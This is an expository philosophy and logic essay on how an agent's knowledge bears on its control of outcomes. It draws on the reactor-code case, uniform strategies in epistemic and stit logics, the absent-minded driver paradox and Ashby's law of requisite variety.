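# Epistemic conditions on agency and control

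## What control, belief and knowledge are, and how to state a claim of control

An agent is any system that selects actions, including thermostats and robots as well as people. An agent controls an outcome when its own selection of actions, not luck, brings about or maintains that outcome across a range of circumstances. Most agents act on incomplete information. In philosophy, an "epistemic condition" is a requirement on what an agent knows or believes. Some epistemic conditions affect what the agent can bring about. For example, nobody can reliably open a safe without information about its combination. Others affect whether the agent acts on purpose, or whether it deserves blame when the action goes badly.

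In 1994 Alfred Mele and Paul Moser published a case that shows why control seems to need epistemic conditions. Beddor and Pavese quote it in full in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*. A nuclear reactor is in danger of exploding. Fred, alone in the control room, knows that only shutting it down will prevent the explosion, and that this requires typing a certain ten-digit code into a certain computer. He knows which computer to use but has no idea what the code is. He decides that typing something is better than doing nothing, so he types the first ten digits that come to mind, which happen to be the right ones.

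### Influence, luck and control

Fred influenced the outcome, since the reactor shut down because of what he typed. He could also make every movement needed to shut it down, because he could press any keys in any order. But he did not control whether the reactor shut down. There are ten billion ten-digit codes, and he had no information that made one more likely than another, so his chance of success was about one in ten billion.

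Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, illustrates the same gap with a safe. Maisy does not know the combination, 448-961-5237, but she can dial those digits. She can therefore open the safe in the weaker sense, which Schwarz calls "effective", because she could form an intention to dial those digits, and that intention would cause her to open it. In the stronger, "transparent" sense, an agent can do something, roughly, if it can do it simply by deciding to. Maisy cannot open the safe in this sense because she does not know which intention would lead her to open it. Schwarz writes that she lacks information, not skill or opportunity. The same is true of Fred.

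A lucky success can look just like control on a single occasion. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, imagines a batter, Frankie, who has never hit a home run and hits the tee more often than the ball during practice. Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run, exactly as he intended. Shepherd would measure Frankie's control by varying the circumstances a little (a pitch one mile per hour faster, a slightly different arc of the swing) and counting how often he still hits a home run.

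Another of Mele and Moser's cases suggests that control is more than a high rate of success. Mike will win twenty dollars on his next throw of two fair dice unless he throws a double six. He throws a seven and wins. His chance of winning was 35 in 36, or about 97 percent (Shepherd gives it as 92). Mele and Moser still deny that he controlled the result, because he had no control over which sides landed face up, and they class his win as statistically reliable luck. Shepherd disagrees, though he admits that his answer is unintuitive. He compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 percent of his free throws. Some of Nash's misses happen because a normally reliable process misfires, and Nash can do nothing about those. Shepherd argues that most intentional action depends somewhere on processes that the agent can neither inspect nor adjust, so reliability is the most that anyone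 can require.

Nash's success rate would fall sharply if he threw the ball without aiming, whereas Mike wins 97 percent of the time however he throws. A success rate is therefore poor evidence of control unless we also know the rate the agent would have reached by acting at random. The two rates are equal for Mike, and also for Fred, who rarely succeeds.

### Belief, credence and knowledge

A belief is a state that represents the world as being some way and guides action accordingly. Philosophers disagree about what else belief requires. Fred believes that there is a code and that the computer will accept it. He believes that the digits he is typing might be the code, but not that they are. A credence, or degree of belief, expresses an attitude like this one as a probability between 0 and 1. Fred is aware of the odds, so his credence that his digits are correct should be near one in ten billion.

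Knowledge takes more than a confident belief that happens to be true. If Fred had instead dreamed of a code the night before, woken up convinced of it, and by coincidence been right, his belief would be true and his credence close to 1. He still would not know the code, because a different dream would have left him just as sure of the wrong digits. His greater confidence would not improve his control over the reactor either, because it would have no connection with which code the computer accepts.

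Philosophers also distinguish knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Fred knows that the reactor is in danger, that a code exists and that it has ten digits, but he does not know how to shut the reactor down. He knows that there is a way to do it, but there is no particular string of digits that he knows would work.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what knowledge how is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes the dispute. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is having the ability to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that it is a kind of knowledge that, namely knowing, of some way, that it is a way for one to do the thing. The case of a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski down a slope, but can still teach others to, seems to support Stanley and Williamson. Ryle's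 defenders can reply that the instructor keeps the ability in a looser sense, because he would succeed in suitable circumstances. Fred's case does not depend on this dispute, because he has neither a reliable ability to shut the reactor down nor knowledge of which digits would do it. Beddor and Pavese give knowledge an even larger role in their theory, which holds that control consists in knowing what one is doing through the exercise of knowledge how.

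### The four parts of a claim of control

"Fred controls the reactor" and "the thermostat controls the temperature" are incomplete. A claim of control has a definite meaning only when the speaker specifies the agent, the outcome, the range of circumstances and the reliability required.

Most of this follows from how Shepherd measures control. He uses the agent's rate of success at a goal across a well-selected set of circumstances, provided that a mental state that sets out the goal helps cause the behaviour each time. This condition limits the measure to creatures with minds. Without it, the measure would apply equally well to machines, and Shepherd notes that engineers and biologists talk about control in much the same way.

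Small changes in the outcome matter a good deal to a claim of control. Shepherd's darts player, Bill, hits the bullseye in 11 throws out of 100, lands within one inch of it in 46 and within five inches in 82. Whether Bill controls where his darts go depends on which of these outcomes the speaker means.

Choosing the circumstances takes even more care. We would learn almost nothing about Frankie from two cases, one hit and one miss. Shepherd counts a set as large enough when further cases no longer change the success rate much. We must also decide which factors stay fixed and which vary. An agent might succeed at a rate of 0.8 across one set of circumstances and 0.26 across another, perhaps because the sets differ in how tired or anxious the agent is. Shepherd opposes combining such rates into one overall score because that would hide why the agent succeeds or fails.

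Whether Fred has control depends on which circumstances we consider. If everything stays exactly as it was, including the correct code and the digits that came into his head, Fred succeeds every time, but this only repeats the lucky event. If the correct code varies over all the codes that might have been right for all Fred knew, his success rate drops to one in ten billion. The claim should also include the deadline, because with unlimited attempts Fred could try every code and be certain of success, though at five seconds a code this could take him nearly 1,600 years. Finally, the description of the agent has to include his information, because Fred with the code on a slip of paper is a very different case from Fred without it.

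The thermostat example comes from Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The thermostat is a regulator, a system that keeps some variable within a target range despite disturbances. Here it must keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. Virgo and colleagues collect all the states that meet the target into a "good set", which serves as the outcome. They then look for a "regulating set", which is a non-empty collection of states inside the good set that the thermostat and its surroundings never leave if they start in it. Starting in the good set is not enough, because a room at 24.9 °C with a scalding radiator is in the good set but about to drift out of it. The mathematical model is deterministic, so starting in the regulating set guarantees that the target is met for ever. A description of a real thermostat would use a weaker standard.

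Virgo and colleagues also emphasise that the target comes from an observer, such as the designer, and is not a physical property of the device. This makes the device different from Fred, whose goal is his own.

Their definition of a good regulator is deliberately minimal, and it is slightly too permissive for a claim of control. For example, a disconnected thermostat might hang on the wall of a cellar that stays at 20 °C all year. The cellar and thermostat together never leave the target range, so the thermostat counts as a good regulator even though it does nothing. The remedy is to include circumstances in which the room would leave the range if the thermostat did not act. The example of Mike and his dice required the same comparison.

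With the four parts filled in, the two claims look like this:

| Part of the claim | Fred | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Fred, at the right computer, without the code | A thermostat with a working sensor and heater |
| Outcome | The reactor shuts down before it explodes | The room stays between 19 and 25 °C |
| Circumstances | Any ten-digit code may be the correct one; there is time for one attempt | The room starts at 21 °C with the radiator cool; the air outside is anywhere from −10 to 15 °C; the windows are shut |
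| Required reliability | At least 99 attempts in 100 | At least 99 hours in 100 |

The outdoor temperatures and reliability figures are only illustrations. A householder might accept 90 hours in 100, but people who live near a reactor would want far better than 99 in 100.

Many disagreements about what a system can do arise because people leave the circumstances unstated. Schwarz, in *Ability, control, and chance*, considers a lift that can carry 5,000 kilograms only when the air is between 0 and 1 °C. He is inclined to say that it can carry that weight, provided somebody cools the air. He adds that it would be correct to say that it cannot in a conversation where nobody is considering such low temperatures. Someone who says it can and someone who says it cannot therefore need not disagree about the lift.

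### How ignorance impairs control

Some failures of control have nothing to do with information. A thermostat that can only switch a heater on and off cannot keep a room below 25 °C in a heatwave, however good its sensor is. When ignorance does cause a failure, it helps to identify the stage at which it does so.

An agent may be unable to pick the right action. Fred and Maisy have this problem, and so does Cyril, another of Schwarz's characters, who can pronounce every digit but cannot recite the first ten digits of π because he does not know them. Shepherd takes a related example from the philosopher Seth Shabo. It is up to Tom whether he picks the lottery ticket on the left, which is the winning ticket, but it does not follow that it is up to him whether he picks the winning ticket.

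Sometimes the agent has picked a suitable action but cannot track how it is going. Frankie shuts his eyes before the pitch, so nothing about the flight of the ball can alter his swing. A thermostat whose sensor has jammed at 22 °C has the same defect, because the heater works but changes in the room's temperature do not affect the switch. Beddor and Pavese point out that an agent can adjust an action to keep it on course only if it successfully monitors what it is doing. But noticing what one is doing is not enough for control. In an example they take from Ryle, a clown tumbles on purpose and a clumsy person tumbles by accident. The clumsy person may well realise what is happening halfway down, but this does not put the fall under his control.

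An agent can also know how to carry out each of its options, and be able to follow its progress, but still be unable to compare the options. Suppose Fred now has the code, and also has a valve that would stop the explosion but release steam over the town. He controls whether the reactor explodes. But he does not control whether the less harmful of the two outcomes happens if he cannot estimate how much harm the steam would do, or what a shutdown would do to a hospital that depends on the reactor's power. He also lacks this control if he is wrongly convinced that he could never bring himself to turn the valve, and so never considers what would follow if he did.

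Information that fixes one of these defects may not fix another. If Fred had the code but the computer did not show which keys it had registered, he would not notice a slip on the seventh digit.

### Which questions need an agent with beliefs

Several questions about control apply to any regulator, even a thermostat. Can it secure the outcome by selecting among its available actions on the information it receives, and how much information does that take? Does its success show that it has a model, meaning roughly a structure that corresponds to how its environment behaves? The formal description that Virgo and colleagues use is enough to pose all these questions. In it, an agent has internal states, a rule that turns its present state into an action, and a rule that changes the state when a sensor reading arrives. Such a system can be ignorant without having a false or missing belief, because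 its sensor gives the same reading in two situations that call for different actions. A thermostat in a warm hallway, for example, may leave a bedroom cold because it gets the same reading whether the bedroom is warm or cold.

Other questions make sense only for a system with beliefs: whether it must know what it is doing to do it intentionally, what it must believe about its own choices while it deliberates, and whether ignorance excuses it when it acts badly. Schwarz holds that only the effective sense of "can" applies to a lift, because a lift is not an epistemic subject. Fred clearly is one. Whether a thermostat is one is contested, since some philosophers attribute beliefs even to simple machines. Anyone who wants to ask these questions about an animal or an AI system has to address that dispute first.

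## Testing whether the agent can bring about the outcome with what it knows

The test for whether an agent can bring about an outcome with what it knows starts with a list of every situation the agent might be in, given its information. Logicians call these situations indistinguishable for the agent. A strategy is a plan that prescribes an action for each state of information the agent may reach. An agent cannot respond to a difference it has no information about, so a strategy it can follow must prescribe the same action in all the situations it cannot tell apart. Logicians call such a strategy uniform. The agent passes the test if at least one uniform strategy brings about the outcome in every situation on the list.

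Fred, who must type an unknown ten-digit code to shut down a reactor, faces 10^10 indistinguishable situations, one for each code that might be correct. In every one of them some action would succeed, namely typing the code that is correct there. But any code he picks succeeds in one situation and fails in the other 9,999,999,999. Two claims that sound alike therefore come apart:

- In each situation, some strategy works: ∀s ∃σ W(s, σ).
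- Some strategy works in each situation: ∃σ ∀s W(s, σ).

Here s ranges over the situations the agent cannot tell apart, σ ranges over its uniform strategies, and W(s, σ) means that σ brings about the outcome in s. To pass the test, the agent needs a single strategy that works in all of these situations. If it has one, then every situation has a strategy that works, but Fred's case shows that the reverse does not hold.

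The restriction to uniform strategies keeps the two claims distinct. "Type the correct code" is not a uniform strategy, because it requires a different action in each of the 10^10 situations and Fred has no information about which one he is in. If it were allowed, it would work in every situation and Fred would pass the test.

Now suppose that Fred remembers the first eight digits, and that the computer shows him whether each code has worked and lets him try again if it hasn't. Only 100 situations remain. He can type the eight digits followed by 00, then 01, and so on up to 99, stopping when the reactor shuts down. This strategy works in all 100 situations if he has time to finish it. At five seconds a code, the search takes at most 500 seconds. Fred passes if the explosion is ten minutes away but fails if it is five minutes away, because he could then try only 60 codes.

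The hallway thermostat fails for the same reason as Fred. It cannot detect whether the bedroom is warm or cold, and neither switching the heater on nor leaving it off is right in both cases.

### Plans that include finding out

Researchers in artificial intelligence met this problem early, because a robot cannot carry out a plan that needs information it will not have. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) traces the logical study of the problem back to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969 and Robert Moore in 1985. The paper's example shows why a strategy should be able to include steps that gather information.

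A doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but does not know whether the patient has a certain allergy. If there is no allergy, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. If there is an allergy, the pills might not help, but surgery certainly will. Neither treatment is safe to choose straight away, but the doctor can test for the allergy first, then give the pills if the result is negative and operate if it is positive. This strategy is uniform even though it leads to different treatments, because the doctor will have different information by the time the treatments differ.

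If no allergy test is available, the doctor knows that some treatment would work, but there is no treatment that he knows would work. If K means "the agent knows that" and φ(x) means "x is a way to achieve the goal", then K∃x φ(x) is true of the doctor but ∃x Kφ(x) is not. Philosophers call these the *de dicto* and *de re* readings of knowing how. They match the two claims about strategies because an agent in these logics knows something exactly when it is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from its own.

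Fervari and colleagues say that an agent knows how to achieve a goal if it has a uniform strategy that it knows will reach the goal and stop after finitely many steps. The agent must also be able to carry out each action wherever the strategy prescribes it. Without this condition, "operate" might count as a strategy for patients nobody can operate on, because an action that never starts has no bad results.

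In their logic, knowing how to achieve each of two goals, such as getting drunk and driving, does not imply knowing how to achieve both together. But if an agent knows how to reach a position in which it will know how to achieve a goal, it already knows how to achieve that goal. For example, if Fred knows that the last two digits are on a card in a drawer, and he has time to fetch it, he knows how to shut the reactor down.

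An agent that knows a goal is already met also counts as knowing how to achieve it, by doing nothing. It can therefore pass the test without controlling anything, like the disconnected thermostat in the cellar. To establish control, we still need to compare what happens with what would happen if the agent did not act.

### Why early logics gave the wrong verdicts

Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman set out in 2002, describes systems in which several agents act at once. Its formula ⟨⟨i⟩⟩φ means that agent i has a strategy that ensures φ whatever the other agents do. In 2003 Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge added an operator for knowledge to produce the logic ATEL.

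The obvious ATEL translation of "Fred knows how to shut the reactor down", K⟨⟨Fred⟩⟩shutdown, is true even when Fred has no idea what the code is. In every situation he considers possible, some sequence of keys would shut the reactor down, so he knows that he has a successful strategy.

One fault is that strategies in the original logic could depend on facts the agent cannot observe. Requiring uniform strategies removes this fault but, as Fervari and colleagues report, does not make the formula K⟨⟨Fred⟩⟩shutdown correct. "Type 0000000000 whatever happens" is a uniform strategy that works in one of Fred's situations, and a different strategy of the same kind works in each of the others. The formula therefore remains true, because a different strategy may make ⟨⟨Fred⟩⟩shutdown true in each situation.

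A correct formula has to hold the strategy fixed while the situation varies. Logicians do this in several ways. Some introduce a "constructive" kind of knowledge, some name the strategy in the formula, and some place the knowledge operator after the choice of strategy but before the claim that it succeeds. Fervari and colleagues instead use a single operator for knowing how.

### Betting on a coin

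The same difficulty appears in stit logic, a family of logics of agency built around the phrase "sees to it that". An agent sees to it that φ if the action it is performing guarantees φ, whatever anyone else does. In *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, Horty and Pacuit (2017) tested ways of adding knowledge to this logic on two examples. In both, one person puts a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and another bets on which side is up. The bettor knows which side is up in the first example but not in the second. She can physically place the winning bet in both, but she is able to win in the sense that requires knowledge only in the first.

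A formula for that kind of ability should be true in the first example and false in the second. Horty and Pacuit showed that the simple candidates do not behave this way in their models:

| What the formula expresses | Bettor knows how the coin lies | Bettor does not know |
|---|---|---|
| She can see to it that she wins | True | True |
| She knows that she can see to it that she wins | True | True |
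| It is possible that she knows she is seeing to it that she wins | False | False |
| She can perform a type of action that she knows guarantees a win | True | False |

The formula for the possibility of knowingly winning is false in both columns because these models represent the agent as knowing which moment she is at, but not which bet she is placing. She therefore never knows that she is winning, even when she can see the coin and bets correctly. If she could tell her two bets apart as she places them, the formula would give the correct result in both examples.

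Horty and Pacuit's solution was to introduce types of action. Betting heads when the coin shows heads and betting heads when it shows tails are different events with different results, but they are actions of the same type. A bettor who cannot see the coin can choose between the types "bet heads" and "bet tails", but she cannot choose "bet correctly", because which type that describes depends on which side the coin shows.

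Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) point out a limitation of this approach in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*. Agents in such models can never be unsure which type of action they are performing, though real agents sometimes are. For example, a man might activate the safety mechanism on one of two detonators without knowing which one it is. To apply the test to him, we would have to describe his options more coarsely, as "activate the mechanism on the detonator in my hand", and leave open which bomb that affects.

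### The absent-minded driver

Fred's search through 100 codes depends on his memory. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (Maubert and Murano, 2018) defines uniformity for agents that remember everything they observe. A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action after any two histories that have the same length and look the same to the agent at every step. Fred's second attempt comes after a longer history than his first, so a uniform strategy allows him to type a different code.

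If Fred immediately forgot each attempt and the screen kept no record, every attempt would look the same to him. Under a uniform strategy that involved no chance, he would type the same code every time and succeed in only 1 of the 100 situations. He would do better to pick one of the 100 codes at random at each attempt. His chance of success within 100 attempts would then be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

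Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, study this kind of forgetting through a driver who sits in a bar planning his journey home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike to him, and he knows that at either one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

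No uniform strategy is certain to get him home. If he plans to exit he will exit at the first intersection and get 0, and if he plans to continue he will end up at the motel and get 1. But suppose he can randomise, and continues with probability p each time he comes to an intersection. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

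4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If he cared only about getting home, he would choose p = 1/2, and even then he would succeed only one time in four. He therefore has very little control over whether he gets home, although the road and the car would allow him to get there.

Piccione and Rubinstein also prove John Isbell's 1957 result that randomising afresh at each decision can give an agent a higher expected payoff than any fixed strategy only if the agent may face two decisions, one after the other, that it cannot tell apart. The driver and the forgetful Fred are both in this position.

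### Reconsidering at the intersection

The driver may want to abandon his plan once he is on the road. Suppose first that he cannot randomise and has planned to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, because his plan takes him through both. Exiting therefore has an expected payoff of 2, whereas his plan gives him 1. He now wants to exit, although his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing unexpected. However, if he concludes that he would have exited at the first intersection too, he must be at the first, and he should continue.

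Randomising does not remove the puzzle. If he follows the plan p = 2/3, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so Piccione and Rubinstein give him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first. Writing α for this credence, his expected payoff from continuing with probability p from now on is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α = 3/5, this is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the planned p = 2/3. So he wants to exit more often than he planned. But if he always reasoned this way, he would reach the second intersection less often, so his credence would have to change too. His credence and his choice of p are consistent only at p = 4/9, where, according to Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, the strategy is worth about 1.19 from the start. Re-optimising at every intersection therefore leaves him worse off than following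 the plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) answers that the driver has different things to consider at the two stages, but that the two are consistent. Its main argument is that a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there. The calculation that gave p = 1/3 assumed that changing his mind now would also change what he does at the other intersection.

Suppose instead that he holds his behaviour at the other intersection fixed at p = 2/3. If he exits now, he gets 0 with probability 3/5 and 4 with probability 2/5, or 1.6 on average. If he continues, he can expect 2 if this is the first intersection and gets 1 if it is the second, which again averages 1.6. Neither action is better, so he has no reason to abandon the plan of continuing two times in three.

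*The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion note by the same three economists, describes this agreement between planning and acting as a general phenomenon. But the agreement depends on how the agent's information is structured. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs variants of the problem in which following the best plan is no longer the best choice when the agent acts.

Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They accept that the driver might control only his present action, but see no compelling reason to treat this as the only correct assumption. They ask why he should regard a change of mind now as no evidence about what he will do at the next intersection, if identical circumstances will lead him to reason identically there. They also think the puzzle is strongest when the driver cannot randomise. In that case,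 holding his action at the other intersection fixed does not remove the puzzle, since a driver who plans to continue everywhere still expects a payoff of 2 from exiting and 1 from continuing.

Another reply treats the driver as two separate agents with the same interests. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) argues that we can and should formulate every decision problem so that any two decisions on the same path are distinguishable. Piccione and Rubinstein object that his formulation has a solution the driver cannot use. If one agent always exits and the other always continues, and each is equally likely to be called first, the average payoff is 2. The driver cannot arrange this, because he cannot tell which of the two agents he is supposed to be.

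An observer measuring the driver's control can avoid part of this dispute by counting how often he reaches each destination over many trips. Those frequencies depend only on the value of p he actually uses. But the observer still has to know that value, and a driver who re-optimises at each intersection will not use the p he chose in the bar. A strategy the agent would abandon halfway should not count towards its control.

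### Groups

With several agents, each member's strategy has to be uniform with respect to that member's own information. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe a bomb squad in which Ethan must secure the detonators of two linked bombs, L and B, and activate their fail-safe mechanisms. Luther and Benji must then each cut one wire at the same moment, Luther on bomb L and Benji on bomb B. All communication has failed, so neither knows what Ethan has managed to do. The right wires depend on it:

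| Fail-safes activated | Luther should cut | Benji should cut |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Red | Red |
| L only | Red | Green |
| B only | Green | Red |
| Neither | Both bombs explode anyway | Both bombs explode anyway |

In each of the first three rows, some pair of cuts would save the squad, but no single pair works in all three. In the last row, no pair works. In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's story, Ethan has activated only B's fail-safe. Luther and Benji both cut red because this gives them the best odds, and bomb L goes off.

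A group that cannot communicate may be unable to use what logicians call its distributed knowledge. In Huang and van der Meyden's *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014), a group has distributed knowledge of whatever its members could deduce by pooling their information. Suppose that Luther finds out whether B's fail-safe is active, and Benji finds out whether L's is. Together they know which row of the table they are in. Yet if both fail-safes are active, neither man knows whether to cut red or green. If each had learned about his own bomb instead, both would have known what to do without communicating.

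Even complete information may not be enough if more than one plan would work. Suppose Fred and a colleague, Ann, are in separate rooms and both know two codes. The reactor will shut down if they type the same code, whichever it is. Two joint strategies are therefore certain to succeed, but if Fred follows one and Ann the other, they fail, so each needs to know which one the other is following.

If Ann and Fred agree on a plan face to face, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Huang and van der Meyden define a fact as common knowledge in a group if it holds in every situation that can be reached from the actual one by a chain of steps, each leading to a situation that some member cannot tell apart from the one before. Their logic also treats the strategy each agent is using as part of the state of the world, so a formula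 can express whether Fred knows Ann's strategy.

Maubert and Murano find that logicians have made different assumptions, often unstated, about whether an agent knows the other agents' strategies. An agent that knows these strategies can rule out any course of events that does not fit them. Both assumptions are realistic, since collaborators who can talk may share their strategies, whereas a component of a distributed computer system often receives only its own.

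A group can still succeed if somebody outside it designs the joint strategy and gives each member a part. If a supervisor separately tells Fred and Ann to type the first code, they will shut the reactor down, even if neither knows that the other got the same instruction. In that case we should count the supervisor as part of the agent that controls the reactor, because Fred and Ann could not have shut it down on their own.

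### The cost of running the test

We can settle simple cases like Fred's by inspection, but the number of strategies grows very quickly. A device with ten possible readings and two actions has 2^10, or 1,024, fixed ways of responding to its current reading. If it responds to its last ten readings instead, it has 10^10 possible states of information and 2^(10^10) strategies.

Computer scientists use algorithms that avoid checking strategies one by one, but these also have limits. Huang and van der Meyden studied how hard it is to check a formula about knowledge and strategies against a description of a system, mainly for agents that respond only to what they currently observe. For the richest version of their logic, the memory needed for this check can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For several restricted versions, it grows only polynomially, which is no worse than for a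 standard logic of time without strategies.

Testing is harder for agents that remember everything. Huang and van der Meyden note that the problem is undecidable for alternating-time temporal logic with imperfect information and perfect memory, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Maubert and Murano report that it is also undecidable whether a group of agents with different information and perfect memory has a joint strategy that meets a given goal.

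They also identify a large class of problems that an algorithm can solve. In the systems they consider, we can rank the agents so that each observes at least as much as the one below, as in a chain of command where everyone reports everything upwards. The result holds when agents do not know one another's strategies. When they do, the problem of finding such strategies is undecidable even with this ranking.

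Some particular claims of control can be checked in principle despite undecidability. If the description of the system is finite and the claim includes a deadline, there are only finitely many strategies to check, although there may be far too many to check in practice.

The agent may have the same trouble as the analyst. In the logic of Fervari and colleagues, an agent always knows whether it knows how to achieve a goal, which is an idealisation. Suppose Fred reads on a notice in the control room that the code is the larger prime factor of a given twenty-digit number. His information now leaves only one possible code, so he passes the test, but he cannot work the code out by hand before the reactor explodes.

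Piccione and Rubinstein allow for this in their reading of indistinguishable situations. A driver may fail to realise that he is at the seventeenth exit because he has forgotten the sixteenth, or because he remembers every exit but cannot infer which one he has reached. If we apply the same reading to Fred, two codes are indistinguishable for him when he cannot work out in the time available which is correct, so he then fails the test, as he should.

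### When certain success is too much to ask

An agent passes the test as stated only if its strategy cannot fail. If Fred has 100 candidate codes and time to try 99 of them, he does not pass, although he will succeed 99 times in 100. He would not pass even if he knew the full code, if the list of situations included one in which the keyboard is broken. If we list every possibility that Fred cannot rule out with certainty, then by this test neither he nor anyone else controls anything.

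We can respond by leaving remote possibilities off the list. This is reasonable when we claim control only under specified circumstances that include a working keyboard. But it does not help when Fred has only 99 attempts, because the hundredth code is no more remote than the others. For that case we need a probabilistic version of the test, in which some uniform strategy must bring about the outcome with probability at least r, where r is the reliability the claim requires (∃σ P(W(σ)) ≥ r). Fred passes at r = 0.99 with 99 attempts. If he knew none of the ten digits, he would need 9.9 billion attempts to be as reliable.

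The probabilities may come from how often each situation arises or from what the agent believes. A claim about what Fred can bring about needs the first kind, because being confident in a code he dreamed doesn't give him more control. His credences matter more when we ask what he should do. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) represent belief with probability measures and connect it to what the agent ought to do, aiming to make judgements of praise and blame precise.

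The probabilistic test also has the drawback that a plan can fail it even if every step passes. Under the strict test, if an agent can guarantee that it reaches a position from which it can guarantee the goal, then it can guarantee the goal. But suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a plan needs two independent steps, each with a 0.99 chance of success. Each step passes, but the plan fails the test because its chance of success is only about 0.98. With ten such steps, the chance falls to about 0.90. We therefore have to apply the threshold to the whole plan, and cannot infer that an agent controls a distant outcome from its reliable control of each step.

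## Working out how much information the control needs

An agent that cannot bring about an outcome with the information it has may be able to do so with more. Information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948, lets us measure how much more it needs. Its unit, the bit, is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

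H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The entropy of n equally likely values is log₂ n bits. A fair coin therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely possibilities has 3 bits, and the unknown ten-digit code that Fred needs has about 33.2 bits. Entropy is lower when some values are likelier than others. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result.

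Mutual information, I(X;C), is the average amount by which learning C reduces uncertainty about X. If Fred remembers the first eight digits of the code, 100 codes remain possible and his uncertainty falls from 33.2 bits to 6.6. His memory therefore holds 26.6 bits of information about the code.

A sensor's error rate is a poor guide to how much information it supplies. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) illustrates this with Shannon's example of a line that carries random 0s and 1s and transmits one symbol in a hundred incorrectly. The line loses about 8 percent of the information, not 1 percent, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. If someone cut the line and the recipient tossed a coin for each symbol, half the symbols would be right, but the sequence would carry no information.

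### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby treated regulation as a game. One player picks a disturbance, the other (the regulator) sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome of each combination. He concentrated on tables in which no response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances.

Suppose that eight kinds of weather, A to H, would leave a room at different temperatures, and that switching on the heater adds 4 °C:

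| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off (°C) | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Heater on (°C) | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |

With the heater on, each of the eight kinds of weather gives a different room temperature, and the same is true with it off. Each final temperature can therefore occur in at most two kinds of weather, one with the heater on and one with it off, so no thermostat can reduce the number of final temperatures below 8/2 = 4. A thermostat reaches this minimum if it switches the heater on in weather A to D and off in E to H, which keeps the room between 19 and 22 °C.

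In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. If we measure variety in bits too, by taking the base-2 logarithm of each number, the variety of the outcomes is at least that of the disturbances minus that of the responses, which here is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. He stressed that the law concerns only which tables can exist, so it does not depend on experiment and no new device could overturn it.

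The number of responses a regulator needs depends on the outcome it is claimed to achieve. Two heater settings are enough to keep this room between 19 and 25 °C, but holding it at exactly 20 °C would take eight settings, some of which would have to cool the room. The responses also have to be the right ones. A heater that added only 1 °C could reduce the final temperatures to four as well, but they would be 16, 18, 20 and 22 °C, and the first two are too cold. A heater that added 10 °C would leave all eight kinds of weather with different final temperatures.

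The regulator's responses also have to depend on the disturbance. A heater that switched among eight settings at random would have 3 bits of variety but would not steady the room. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) makes this explicit by rewriting the law in terms of entropy and mutual information:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(response; disturbance).

If the thermostat's sensor has only two readings, "warm" and "cold", the mutual information is at most 1 bit, however many settings the heater has.

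One of Ashby's exercises shows how large the shortfall can be. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. Ten signallers send him intelligence, each at 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, with 2 bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the ten million he would need to respond to everything the enemy does. Even with complete intelligence, he could not fully regulate the battle, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

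This calculation assumes that every difference in the enemy's manoeuvres would affect the battle, but many might not. Ashby allowed for this by letting each outcome appear up to k times under the same response, which lowers the minimum variety of the outcomes by a further log₂ k bits. For example, if insulation left the eight kinds of weather with only four different effects on the room, each shared by two kinds, two heater settings could reduce the number of final temperatures to two. A tortoise's shell similarly makes different blows and bites have the same effect, and it works without any information about them.

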